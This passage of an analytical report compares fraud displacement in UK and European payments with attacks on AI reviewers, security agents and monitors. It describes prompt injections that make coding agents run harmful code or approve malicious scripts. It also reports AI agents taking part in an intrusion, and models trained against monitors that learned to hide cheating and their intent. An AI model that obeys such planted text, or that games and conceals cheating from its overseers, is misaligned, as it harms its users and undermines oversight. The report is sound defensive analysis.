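| 2024 | £3.9m | £412.5m | £146 |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | £132 |

Most of the shift to remote purchases had happened by 2016, when they made up 70% of card fraud, compared with 71% in 2025. Counterfeiting was by then too small to explain much of the later rise in remote losses. Between 2016 and 2018, counterfeit losses fell by £21 million and remote losses rose by £74 million, so counterfeiters who switched to remote fraud can account for at most 28% of the rise.

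The American figures cover the period of the switch itself. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Even if all the lost in-person fraud had moved to remote payments, it would explain only about two thirds of the increase there.

Online shopping was also growing, which raises fraud even if criminals don't change their behavior. In Europe, fraud took 9.1 cents of every €100 in remote card payments in 2024, compared with 0.7 cents for in-person payments. The remote share of card spending rose from 22% in early 2022 to 28% in late 2024. At constant fraud rates, that shift alone would raise card fraud by a fifth, from 2.55 to 3.05 cents per €100. However, remote payments went from about 17 times as risky as in-person payments to 13 times.

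Losses per pound spent are a better measure of fraud than total losses. In Britain, card fraud fell only 4% between 2016 and 2025, from £618 million to £595 million, but card spending grew by about 40%. Fraud per £100 spent therefore fell by about a third, from 8.4p to 5.7p. Criminals also had to commit fraud on more than twice as many cards to take slightly less money from remote purchases.

Card chips are an automated defense that doesn't use AI. Their introduction can show where criminals go when a cheap attack stops working. In this case they moved largely to the next cheapest, as in Böhme and Moore's weakest-link model. But a chip only proves that the card is real and doesn't judge whether a payment looks legitimate, so this history can't show how hard criminals would search for blind spots in an AI model.

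### Strong authentication

Since 2020, European rules have required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. Customers must give two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. Card payments with this check generally have lower fraud rates than those without it. EBA (2025) reports that the card fraud rate was 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require the check, than for domestic payments. Some of that gap probably has other causes, since foreign payments are riskier in general and criminals choose shops that don't ask for a second proof.

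Among bank transfers, by contrast, those with strong authentication have a higher fraud rate than those without it. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank think this is because banks ask for it mainly on large or risky transfers. Raw fraud rates can therefore make a useful check look harmful.

Only 40% of electronic card payments had strong authentication in 2024, and 79% of the rest were contactless, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. The average fraudulent card payment in Europe was worth €76, perhaps partly because criminals stay below the limits at which banks ask for more proof.

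Criminals also get past the check by persuading customers to hand over their one-time codes. UK Finance credits the codes with reducing the average loss per case, though they no longer stop these criminals altogether. Persuading each victim takes some work, so the check adds effort to every such attempt.

### When the customer makes the payment

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal persuades a customer to send the money herself. The bank's checks correctly confirm that she is the account holder and wants to pay.

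British scams come in two broad kinds. In one, the criminal redirects a payment meant for someone else, for instance by posing as the victim's solicitor or bank. In the other, the victim pays the intended recipient, who is a fraudster selling a fake investment or a car that doesn't exist. The table also covers unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment himself, and the prevented amounts are for this type only.

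| Year | Unauthorised losses | Unauthorised fraud prevented | Scams with a redirected payment | Scams with a dishonest recipient | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £784m | £1,616m | £220m | £201m | £1,205m |
| 2021 | £730m | £1,365m | £284m | £299m | £1,314m |
| 2022 | £727m | £1,168m | £241m | £245m | £1,212m |
| 2023 | £709m | £1,252m | £198m | £262m | £1,168m |
| 2024 | £744m | £1,510m | £160m | £324m | £1,228m |
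| 2025 | £703m | £1,681m | £139m | £437m | £1,280m |

Scam losses rose by 37% over these five years, while unauthorised losses fell by 10%. The trend continued in the first half of 2026, when scam losses were 22% higher than a year earlier and unauthorised losses were 2% lower, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

Europe shows the same shift. Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although it stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Fraudulent bank transfers grew by 24% to €2.5 billion, and the share that involved manipulating the payer rose from 65% to 74%. Transfer fraud involving manipulation therefore grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion, while all other transfer fraud fell slightly.

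### Did the criminals move?

If better automated checks had driven thieves from stolen cards to scams, attempts at unauthorised fraud should have fallen. The British figures allow a rough test of this, because losses plus prevented losses give the total amount that criminals tried to take.

Attempted unauthorised fraud did fall by £304 million between 2020 and 2021, while scam losses rose by £163 million. But more than two thirds of the fall was in cheque fraud, and it seems unlikely that many cheque forgers became investment advisers. Between 2022 and 2025 attempts rose by 26%, from £1.90 billion to £2.38 billion, and scam losses rose by 19%. Criminals seem to have been putting more effort into both. (The figures for attempts may count a thief several times if he keeps trying after a refusal.)

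Displacement is more plausible between the two kinds of scam. Banks now compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, which can expose a false solicitor but not a fraudster who uses his own account name. Someone who trusts an investment adviser will probably also ignore the bank's warnings. Losses from redirected payments fell by £145 million between 2021 and 2025, while losses to dishonest recipients rose by £138 million. Both scams need accounts to receive the money and people who can talk to victims, so a gang could switch fairly easily.

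The near match is partly a coincidence of dates. Redirected-payment scams and scams by dishonest recipients both declined between 2021 and 2023, and the second kind grew only after that. But UK Finance counts a scam when the bank confirms it, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report one, so some of the losses counted in 2025 began in 2023 or 2024, closer to the fall in redirected payments.

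Faster payments are another possible cause, but they don't explain the growth in Britain since 2020. Criminals like Britain's instant transfer system because they can move the money on before anyone notices. The system carried 83% of scam losses in 2020 and 80% in 2025. In a group of EU countries, the number of instant transfers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, while the number of fraudulent ones grew by 175%. The value of fraud grew more slowly than the value of instant transfers, so victims lost less per €100 sent. This evidence suggests that instant payments attract more fraud attempts, but not necessarily larger losses relative to their use.

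The figures could also rise because more victims report scams, particularly once they can expect a refund, but Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found no evidence that victims had become more likely to claim. In January 2025, only 24% of British consumers knew about the new right to a refund, and just half of scam victims asked for their money back.

It is harder to rule out that scams grew because of new scam organisations. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, describe compounds where criminal networks force trafficked people to work as scammers. They say that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Forced labour and AI both lower the labour costs of running scams. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, said that scams involving AI had risen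 by almost 400% in a year, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026), though some of that rise may come from victims becoming quicker to suspect AI. If labour costs have fallen, scams would have grown even if card fraud had not become harder.

Total British fraud losses rose by 6% between 2020 and 2025, but consumer prices rose by about a quarter, so the losses fell in real terms.

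### Who pays for a scam

A bank has more reason to stop fraud when it bears the losses. In Europe, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, so a bank that prevented a €1,000 loss saved itself at most about €150. Customers bore only 38% of the losses from card fraud.

Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most consumers who fall for a scam, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule also covers very small businesses and charities, and it applies only to transfers within the UK. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Many large banks had already refunded their own customers under a voluntary code, so the biggest change was for receiving banks.

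Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank could prevent £100,000 of scams by spending £30,000 a year on finding accounts that receive stolen money. Before the rule, the receiving bank had no financial reason to do it. If victims now get 88% of their money back and the bank pays half of that, it saves £44,000, which is more than the work costs. It would still have no financial reason to spend £60,000 on the same result, although victims and banks together would gain £40,000. The rule therefore gives banks a reason to prevent more fraud, but still less than would be best for everyone.

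So far, refunds don't seem to have made many customers careless or led many to invent scams. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer hadn't been careful enough, and 0.5% because they judged the claim fraudulent. Some banks told Frontier Economics that they suspected more false claims than they could prove.

### First results of the British rule

Frontier, a consultancy the Payment Systems Regulator hired to evaluate the rule, compared the rule's first year with 2023. The value of scams over the instant transfer system fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%, counting scams the rule doesn't cover. Total refunds didn't change, because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller loss.

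The pattern across banks suggests that the rule caused part of the fall. Scam payments fell by 52% to 94%, as a share of the value of all transfers received, at the five banks with the worst record for receiving them. The largest fall among the five banks with the best record was 23%. The worst banks had the most to lose from the rule, but they also had the most room to improve, and some may have had an unusually bad 2023.

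Frontier found a 21% fall, while UK Finance reports a 19% rise for 2025. The figures differ mainly because Frontier dates a scam by when the victim paid. Frontier also counts only scams that victims reported within six months, which makes recent months comparable with earlier ones but leaves out many investment scams. When Frontier used the claim date and excluded investment scams, the two sets of figures broadly agreed.

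Slow reporting is a weaker explanation for 2026. An investment scam reported after 18 months would have begun around when the rule did, or later. Losses to advance fee scams, in which victims pay a fee or deposit for something that never arrives, rose by 73% in the first half of the year, and victims usually notice these scams sooner. Refunds under the rule reached a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026), though they would have risen for a while anyway because the rule covers only payments made after it began. The fall in Frontier's first year may not have lasted.

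Some scams also moved to payments outside the rule. Consumers' losses from transfers abroad were fairly stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million that year to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule, and Frontier's main estimate already includes many of them. The consumer group Which? also points to scam transfers within the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover. The number of these transfers nearly quadrupled in 2025, although they cost victims only £9.2 million.

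Whether the rule has paid for itself depends on how much of the £39 million increase in losses abroad is displacement. Frontier subtracts banks' extra costs of £44 million to £56 million a year from the £73 million fall in scams to get a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, but it doesn't count the extra losses abroad. If the rule caused all of them, the true fall was £34 million, less than the rule cost. The rule breaks even if it caused between 44% and 74% of the increase, depending on banks' costs, and loses money if it caused more.

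Frontier doesn't estimate that share, and it considers its estimate of the benefit conservative. If scams that victims report late fell as much as the others, the annual reduction would be £91 million instead of £73 million. Scams might also have grown without the rule, and preventing a scam spares the victim distress that a refund doesn't remove.

### Passing as a real customer

Many banks now open accounts online, using software to compare a photo of an identity document with a selfie or short video and check that a live person is in front of the camera. Criminals who need accounts for stolen money try to pass these checks with deepfakes (AI-generated images or videos of a person) or synthetic identities, which combine real and invented details into someone who doesn't exist.

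If fraudsters could reliably get fake identities past this check, they might no longer be limited by a shortage of money mules. As a hypothetical example, suppose a mule keeps £900 of each £9,000 transfer, and each attempt to open an account with a fake identity costs £20. Fake accounts are then cheaper than mules if more than one attempt in 45 succeeds, so the software would have to block nearly 98% of attempts to keep mules the cheaper option. A fake identity that passes at one bank may also pass at others that buy the check from the same supplier.

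Identity crime is rising in Britain. Cifas, which runs a national fraud database, recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, its highest total yet, and 72% of them were identity-based crimes (RegTech Analyst, *Fraud rises 6% as identity crime dominates UK cases*). It recorded over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*). Jadhav (2026) reports in *Cifas analysis shows UK needs better detection for record identity fraud* that identity fraud had reached its highest share yet and that money mule cases had also risen sharply.

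TransUnion's *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026) interprets similar trends as displacement, with criminals moving from easily detected fraud to attacks that get past identity checks. The company, which sells identity checks, found that the overall rate of suspected digital fraud fell to 3.8% in 2025 while account takeovers and fraudulent new accounts grew. Those figures are also consistent with a general increase in identity crime alongside a fall in crude attempts. None of these counts separates deepfakes from attacks that use stolen documents and passwords.

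Banks' own losses have not yet surged. The number of British card accounts that criminals opened in someone else's name fell by 13% in 2025, and takeovers of existing card accounts fell by 10%. Telephone banking losses fell by 53% to £7.9 million, the lowest on record, even though AI can imitate voices and some banks use software to recognise their customers by voice. UK Finance says the voice checks still work well, though fewer people now bank by phone.

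These figures would leave out an account that a criminal opens only to receive stolen money. The bank holding the account may lose nothing at first, and the theft shows up as a scam on another bank's customer. Under the British rule, the receiving bank now has to pay half the refund, so a weak identity check costs it money even when the victim banks elsewhere. The receiving bank still pays nothing when a victim sends money from abroad.

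## Attacks on AI reviewers and security agents

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is judging as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore try to control the model by putting instructions in the material, which is called prompt injection. A research paper or a computer program can carry such instructions for any AI system that reads it, including one that monitors other AI systems. A fraudster can make a payment look ordinary to a scoring model, but can't use the payment to give the model instructions. A human reviewer who found the words "approve this application" inside an application would probably reject it.

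Perez and Ribeiro gave the first academic account of prompt injection in 2022, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026). A year later, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts the instruction in material that the model retrieves and so never has to interact with the model directly.

An attacker's gain from fooling an AI system depends on what the system is allowed to do. If he fools a filter that only sorts files, someone still has to open the bad file. An agent can run commands and read passwords, so an attacker who controls it may not need anyone else's help. Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in is worth $5,000 to him, and that one in 50 of the bad files a filter passes leads to one. Fooling the filter is then worth $100 on average, while fooling an agent that runs the file itself is worth $5,000. If a bypass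 costs $50,000 to find and works 60% of the time, and attempts cost nothing, he breaks even after about 833 attempts on the filter or 17 on the agent.

### The AI Now study

In *Double Agents* (July 2026), Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a US policy institute, showed that attackers could turn security agents against their users. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that companies also use to look for security flaws. They added harmful files to a copy of geopy, a free software library for looking up map coordinates, and asked each agent to perform security testing on it. Both agents ran the researchers' program on the user's computer without asking for approval. A real attacker could then have stolen passwords or broken into other machines, but the researchers stopped there.

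The researchers tested the attack on Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on Codex with GPT-5.5. They designed it for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other three, so models from two companies shared the weakness. In some runs the newer Claude models detected something wrong with the files but ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library contained any prompt injections, both answered no.

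The attack works only if users switch on a mode in which an AI classifier approves commands it rates as safe, and then have the agent review code they don't control (The Hacker News, 2026). Nobody had reported criminals using it. The AI Now Institute says the attack succeeded numerous times but gives no success rate. The study also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether developers would have avoided the trap more often.

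Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies what they had found, although the attack falls outside the companies' policies for reporting security flaws. Neither had responded to a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*. Anthropic had released three patches in six months for an earlier kind of injection that this attack doesn't use. Both companies have released newer models since the study.

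The AI Now Institute argues that nobody can fix the flaw within the model. It advises against letting any agent read untrusted material if the agent can run code, reach critical systems or produce output that informs security decisions. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, which works on tracing the origin of AI content, agrees that training won't remove the weakness. But he told Infosecurity Magazine (*Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*) that this doesn't rule out AI for defence. He blames setups that give one process untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems.

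Mahammadli proposes separating those powers, which directly reduces what a bypass is worth. In the illustration, fooling an agent that could read files but not run them would be worth $100, the same as fooling the filter. Separation isn't perfect, since researchers have found ways out of the closed environments in which agents run code, including Claude Code's. Still, AI Now's advice seems too strict when the AI only sorts. Taken literally, it would rule out using a language model to screen mail for fraud, even if the model stopped far more fraud than it let through.

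### How well injections work in the laboratory

Training can make successful injections rarer and more expensive without eliminating them. *SecPO* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, a freely available model, to resist injections, which made successful attacks about ten times rarer. The attacks that still succeeded cost the attacker $34.90 on average, up from $5.92, and took 227 queries to the model, up from 109.

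These averages exclude what attackers spend on failed attacks. If training cut the success rate from 40% to 4%, and a failed attack cost as much as a successful one, spending per success would rise from about $15 to about $870, or 59-fold. That would deter a criminal who makes $50 from each victim, but not one who wants the passwords to a company's servers.

The attacks that still worked after training were also hard to notice. In one set of tests, the model still completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks. Users who get the work they asked for have little reason to look for anything else, so such a bypass could affect many people before anyone notices it.

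*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested AI systems that help security teams by summarising computer logs and recommending a response. Attackers can influence what the logs contain, and injections placed in them succeeded 26.6% of the time on average. The best of three defences cut that to 11.8%. In the recommendation tests, a successful injection led the model to advise taking no action on a confirmed attack. At least some of the results come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so current models may do better.

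Even an 11.8% success rate might not be enough for an intruder whose break-in sets off several alerts. If the AI had an independent 11.8% chance of dismissing each of five alerts, it would dismiss all five in about one in 44,000 break-ins. But text that fools a model once will probably fool it again, so the real chance could be much closer to 11.8%.

Some defences look for instructions in places where there shouldn't be any. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* describes one that marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it. This cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. An attacker can avoid such defences by planting a false statement instead of an instruction, although that doesn't always work. In an experiment the paper cites, Thornton (2026) inserted comments claiming that someone had already audited the code. The comments made no significant difference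 to the verdicts of the eight AI models that reviewed it.

### Attempts in real use

Academics were among the first people known to have used hidden instructions on AI reviewers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden text in 17 research papers requesting a favourable review from AI systems. The papers' lead authors were at 14 institutions in eight countries. One co-author defended the instructions as a way to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Nikkei didn't establish whether the instructions improved any paper's reviews. Authors can also raise their scores without hidden text, as Baumann and colleagues did by having AI rewrite papers.

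Emails and malware have also carried such text. In August 2025, a malware analyst who publishes as Anurag described a phishing email that imitated a Gmail notice and contained hidden text for AI security tools. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) mentions two similar finds. In 2025, the security company Check Point reported malware containing a message to AI tools that the code was harmless, but the message failed on the models Check Point tried. Socket, another security company, found malicious software packages containing text meant to make AI tools refuse to analyse them.

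In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs other people's code on its network, found scripts with messages meant to convince its AI auditors that the scripts were safe. Many of the users behind them seemed to be running proxy services, which hide where internet traffic comes from. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) measured how much such messages help attackers. Researchers added similar messages to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and gave the scripts to seven models.

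Without the messages, the models caught 67.3% of the scripts on average. The messages cut this to 53.3% where they worked best and raised it to 99% where they were most conspicuous. One of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%. Cloudflare concluded that, for most of the strongest models, such text did more to expose a script than to hide it. The models caught only 12% to 18% of one group of malicious scripts for reasons unrelated to the messages, so an attacker had better options than prompt injection.

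Some models also returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict, so defenders have to decide in advance how to handle scripts without one. If they block all of these scripts, they block some honest users, and if they allow them all, attackers only need to confuse the model.

Some people plant instructions for reasons other than money. In May 2026, Ars Technica reported that the maintainer of jqwik, a free testing tool, had added an undisclosed instruction for AI coding agents to delete code. Claude Code recognised the instruction and stopped, but other agents didn't. According to the headline, the maintainer was fed up with people who let AI write their programs.

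Prompt injections are also spreading on ordinary web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes reports by Google and the security company Forcepoint, and Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* covers injections observed on the web. These pages can target any AI agent that browses, so many may be unrelated to defence.

Criminals have started to sell prompt injection tools. Proofpoint, which sells email security, found people on closed forums developing, refining and advertising them (*Notes from Underground*). Prices start at about $150 a month, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). The exploit kits that Allodi priced several years earlier cost over six times as much per week. The low price, which is only an asking price, could mean that these tools are easy to make or that buyers don't expect much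 from them.

### Few measured losses

Nearly all the evidence on how often these attacks succeed comes from laboratories. The attempts reported in real use are 17 papers, a handful of emails, scripts and software packages, an unclear number of web pages, and some advertisements. Hardly any of the reports give a success rate.

None of these reports gives a figure for the losses from an injection that got past an AI reviewer or security agent. The closest case with a count of victims is the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI assistant, which Meta blamed on a bug in separate code. According to the security company Tenet, a single fake bug report hijacked an AI agent at a company worth $250 billion and then more than 100 others. This suggests that one injection could reach many targets, but the case falls between a demonstration and an attack, because researchers sent the fake report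 and weren't trying to do damage.

The lack of measured losses doesn't show that losses are small, because successful injections tend to go unnoticed. If an AI tool passes a malicious email, it records the email as harmless, so nobody has a reason to look at it again. Researchers mostly find injections that failed or that came to light in some other way.

### What people miss

The alternative to an AI reviewer is often a tired person or no reviewer at all. OpenAI says one of its models found thousands of security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system whose code people have been reading for decades. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, a model caught almost all phishing emails, though these were not the emails that had fooled more than half of the human participants.

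Attackers were already getting malicious code into widely used software without fooling an AI reviewer. AI Now cites a campaign in May 2026 that poisoned more than 5,500 code repositories on GitHub. Few companies have the staff to read all the outside code they use, so if they refuse to let an AI check it, it may go unchecked.

People can also approve an agent's commands one at a time, but they soon stop reading them, which Anthropic calls "prompt fatigue". Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The user would see a malicious request about once every 100 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

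Speed is another problem for human defenders. In July 2026, a test of AI agents led to an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) recounts that investigators reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions that took place over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need 37 eight-hour days to review them.

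### Decoys against AI attackers

Attackers who use AI agents can also be vulnerable to planted text. Defenders have long put fake passwords and files in their networks and waited for an intruder to touch them. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, designed decoys that exploit weaknesses specific to language models, for instance by trapping an agent in a loop.

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, tested them against seven AI models in an Amazon cloud account set up for the purpose (*Making attacking agents pay*, October 2026). Each model started with limited access and had two hours to complete up to nine objectives, such as reading protected data. The account already contained ordinary decoys that raise an alarm. Tracebit then added nine other kinds meant to mislead the agents or waste their time.

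| | Ordinary decoys only | With all nine added |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives completed per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Runs that completed at least one | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that had completed one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Spending on AI per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

The added decoys cut the number of completed objectives by 91% and made each one 23 times as expensive. One decoy, a fake security report that described real targets as decoys, had much of this effect on its own. With it, four of the models succeeded in 2 out of 40 runs, down from 39 out of 40.

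The higher cost probably matters least. At $31.10 an objective, breaking into a company's cloud account would still be very cheap, and Tracebit says that some attackers have plenty of money and can run many attempts at once. If each run has an independent 19% chance of success, five runs have about a 65% chance of at least one success. The delay is more useful because it gives the defender more time to respond to the first alarm. In Tracebit's earlier tests, published in July, no agent exploited a weakness without also setting off an alarm.

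Those July tests used a single decoy containing text that triggered the attacking model's own safety rules. Across five models and 152 runs, the share of runs in which the attacker gained full control of the account fell from 57% to 5%.

The strongest attackers may be harder to stop. Against all nine added decoys, OpenAI's Astra completed at least one objective in 8 of 10 runs, and its average fell from 2.4 objectives per run to 1.1. Its cost per objective rose about ninefold, compared with an average of 23-fold. Tracebit also reports that more capable models are harder to deceive. But it tested each model only about ten times per setup, in one environment, and the attackers had no chance to study the decoys and try again. Tracebit has published the texts from its July tests, so a careful attacker could screen them out.

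Decoys and attacks on AI defenders both work because a model may act on text its opponent has planted. Training models to ignore such text would protect security agents, but it would also help criminals who use the same models to attack.

### Has attacker effort moved?

Most known attempts look like additions to existing attacks. The phishing email from August 2025 still tried to trick a person, and the malware that Check Point found was still malware. Adding a few lines for an AI reader takes almost no effort, so criminals don't have to give up anything else. ThreatCluster's *Cybercriminals Exploit Adversarial Prompt Injection Techniques Against AI Defenses*, an AI-generated summary of Proofpoint's findings and other reports, says that criminals still focus on human targets, but its timeline says they are moving away from attacking people directly. It gives no count for either claim.

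Developing a reliable bypass, however, takes time and skill that criminals could use elsewhere. The tools on sale suggest that some people are doing this work. But if a few developers rent out what they build, most attackers can add prompt injection for $150 a month without otherwise changing how they work.

A company could begin to tell whether attackers have shifted their effort or added to it by counting attacks on its staff and on its AI reviewer, before and after it adopts the AI. Suppose it used to see 1,000 attempts a month to trick its staff. If it now sees 700, plus 300 aimed at the AI, effort has probably shifted. If it still sees 1,000, plus 300 aimed at the AI, the new attacks have come on top of the old ones. Attacks on staff could rise or fall for other reasons, so the company would need to compare itself with similar companies that hadn't adopted AI. If attacks on those companies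 rose as its own fell, criminals may have moved to them instead.

Counts of injections over time would also help. Google's researchers used a collection of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, which is large enough to show whether injections are becoming more common. But the collection leaves out social media, and counting pages doesn't measure how much work went into them. Comparing records of what criminals pay for injection tools and for ordinary phishing tools would show more about effort.

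Alarms from decoys are a less reliable guide. Gans shows that these alarms can become rarer while attacks on real targets continue at the same rate. To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose a genuine key earns an intruder $100 and a decoy costs him $100 because he gets caught. If half the keys are decoys, he breaks even on average and is just willing to try one. If there are 90 of each and every key attracts one intruder, the defender gets 90 alarms and loses 90 genuine keys.

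Now suppose intruders can check a key for $10 without raising an alarm. When half the keys are fake, a check saves $50 on average, so every intruder checks and the decoys catch nobody. To make checking not worth $10, the defender has to cut decoys to a tenth of the keys that intruders are willing to try, or 10 decoys alongside the 90 genuine keys. Alarms fall from 90 to 10, but the defender still loses 90 genuine keys. If AI makes such checks cheaper, a security team could see far fewer alarms and wrongly conclude that attackers had gone elsewhere.

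An AI reviewer's own count of injections also leaves out the ones that fooled it. To estimate how many got through, a company could have people search a random sample of the reviewer's approvals for hidden instructions. If they found 5 in a sample of 10,000 from a million approvals, the estimate would be about 500.

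## When AI supervises AI

Companies also use AI systems, called monitors, to check the outputs or actions of their own AI systems, because agents now do far more work than people can read. The intruders at Hugging Face in July 2026 were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, recounts that about 1,200 of these agents shared a message board inside OpenAI and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI realised that the agents were its own only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

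A monitor can read an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes as it works), or signals from inside the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, from detectors that read a model's internal activity to an automated investigation, after which people respond. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute added live monitoring to its tests after agents in one of them took sustained action against real people.

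### A small sample or every task

In this example with invented numbers, a company's AI agents complete 100,000 tasks a day, ten of which are harmful. People can read 1,000 tasks a day and recognise 90% of the harmful ones they read. A monitor can read every task and flags 70% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones. People then read the flagged tasks.

| | People read a random 1% | A monitor reads everything |
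|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people read per day | 1,000 | 507 |
| Harmful tasks stopped per day | 0.09 | 6.3 |
| Harmful tasks that get through per day | 9.91 | 3.7 |

By reviewing a random sample, people stop one harmful task about every 11 days. With the monitor, they stop 70 times as many and read half as much. The monitor would have to miss 99% of the harmful tasks for the random sample to work equally well.

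In the earlier fraud example, a 2% human audit was enough to make the bypass unprofitable because the fraudster had to repeat the same trick hundreds of times. But an AI agent's harmful acts may be rare and all different, so a small sample would seldom include one.

### Three opponents

A monitor may face an outsider who wants a harmful act approved, a user who misuses the system, or the supervised model itself.

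The economic models fit the outsider best. He usually wants money, and may use prompt injection to make an agent send him a payment or a password. If a monitor watches the agent, he has to get past both, but one bypass may work on both if they run on the same model and read the same planted text.

A user who wants help with a fraud or a weapon sees every answer, so he can keep testing until the provider closes his account. He may need only one answer, so fixing a bypass quickly may do little good. He can also switch to a freely available model on his own computer, where nobody monitors him. When a provider sees misuse fall, the misuse may therefore have moved elsewhere.

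Unlike a human attacker, the supervised model has no costs to recover and no other business to move into. It can also exploit the supervising model's mistakes without intending to deceive anyone, because training can reinforce whatever behavior the supervisor wrongly approves.

| Assumption | Outsider | User | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when attempts cost more than they earn | Usually | Only if he wants money | No |
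| Can give up or go elsewhere | Yes | Yes, including to models without a monitor | No, but misbehaviour can continue where monitoring is weak |
| Pays to search for a bypass | Yes | Yes | No, the developer pays for training |
| Learns from failed attempts | If he can see the result | Until he loses his account | If the monitor's verdicts affect training |
| Needs a long reach | Usually | Often not | No, but every copy of the model behaves the same way |

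### Training in place of money

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. If a monitor's approval raises the score, training favours whatever the monitor approves, including bad work that looks acceptable. Training therefore drives the search for ways past the monitor, as money does for human attackers.

Hochberg works out when this happens. In his model, completing a task earns a reward of 1. Cheating costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. The monitor detects overt cheating with probability d₁ and concealed cheating with a lower probability d₂. If the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, the average payoffs are

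overt cheating: 1 − d₁ − k

concealed cheating: 1 − d₂ − c − k

Concealment is the better choice for the attacker whenever the drop in the chance of detection (d₁ − d₂) is greater than what the attacker gives up to achieve it (c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor catches 90% of overt cheating and 20% of concealed cheating. Cheating takes 0.02 units of effort, concealing it takes another 0.05, and honest work on a solvable task takes 0.20.

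| Behaviour | Payoff before the penalty | Payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Honest work on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.93 | 0.73 |

When a task is clearly solvable for the model, the penalty works because honest work now gets the most reward. On unsolvable tasks, honest work gets no reward, so training favours concealed cheating unless the monitor catches more than 93% of it. When it is unclear whether the model can solve a task, concealed cheating has the highest expected reward once the chance that the task is unsolvable exceeds about 9%.

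If 30% of tasks are unsolvable and the model can identify them, the penalty reduces cheating from all tasks to 30% of them, while the share of tasks that the monitor flags falls from 90% to 6%. A developer who watches only the flags will think the penalty has removed 93% of the cheating, when it has removed 70%.

A fine on top of the lost reward could remove the rest. In this example, the fine would have to be more than 3.65 times the reward, and larger if the monitor sometimes flags honest work. The right amount depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses, so the developer can't work it out from the monitor's flags.

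Hochberg prefers to fix any flaw that lets cheating earn a reward, so that a model gains nothing by hiding its cheating. Developers can also reward a model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, as OpenAI has begun to do. When OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag a training sample, it leaves the rewards unchanged, because penalising the sample could teach models to hide their misbehaviour. OpenAI has argued that a model that isn't punished for its written reasoning has no reason to censor it.

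### Experiments on training against monitors

Nobody has measured the costs and detection rates in Hochberg's model for a real AI system, but he lists nine experiments that broadly fit it. In three, the researchers reported only concealment. In the other six, the result depended on how they trained the AI. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised an AI when a second AI read its reasoning and caught it cheating. The first AI was more capable and better behaved after limited training, but after prolonged training it still cheated and no longer revealed its intent.

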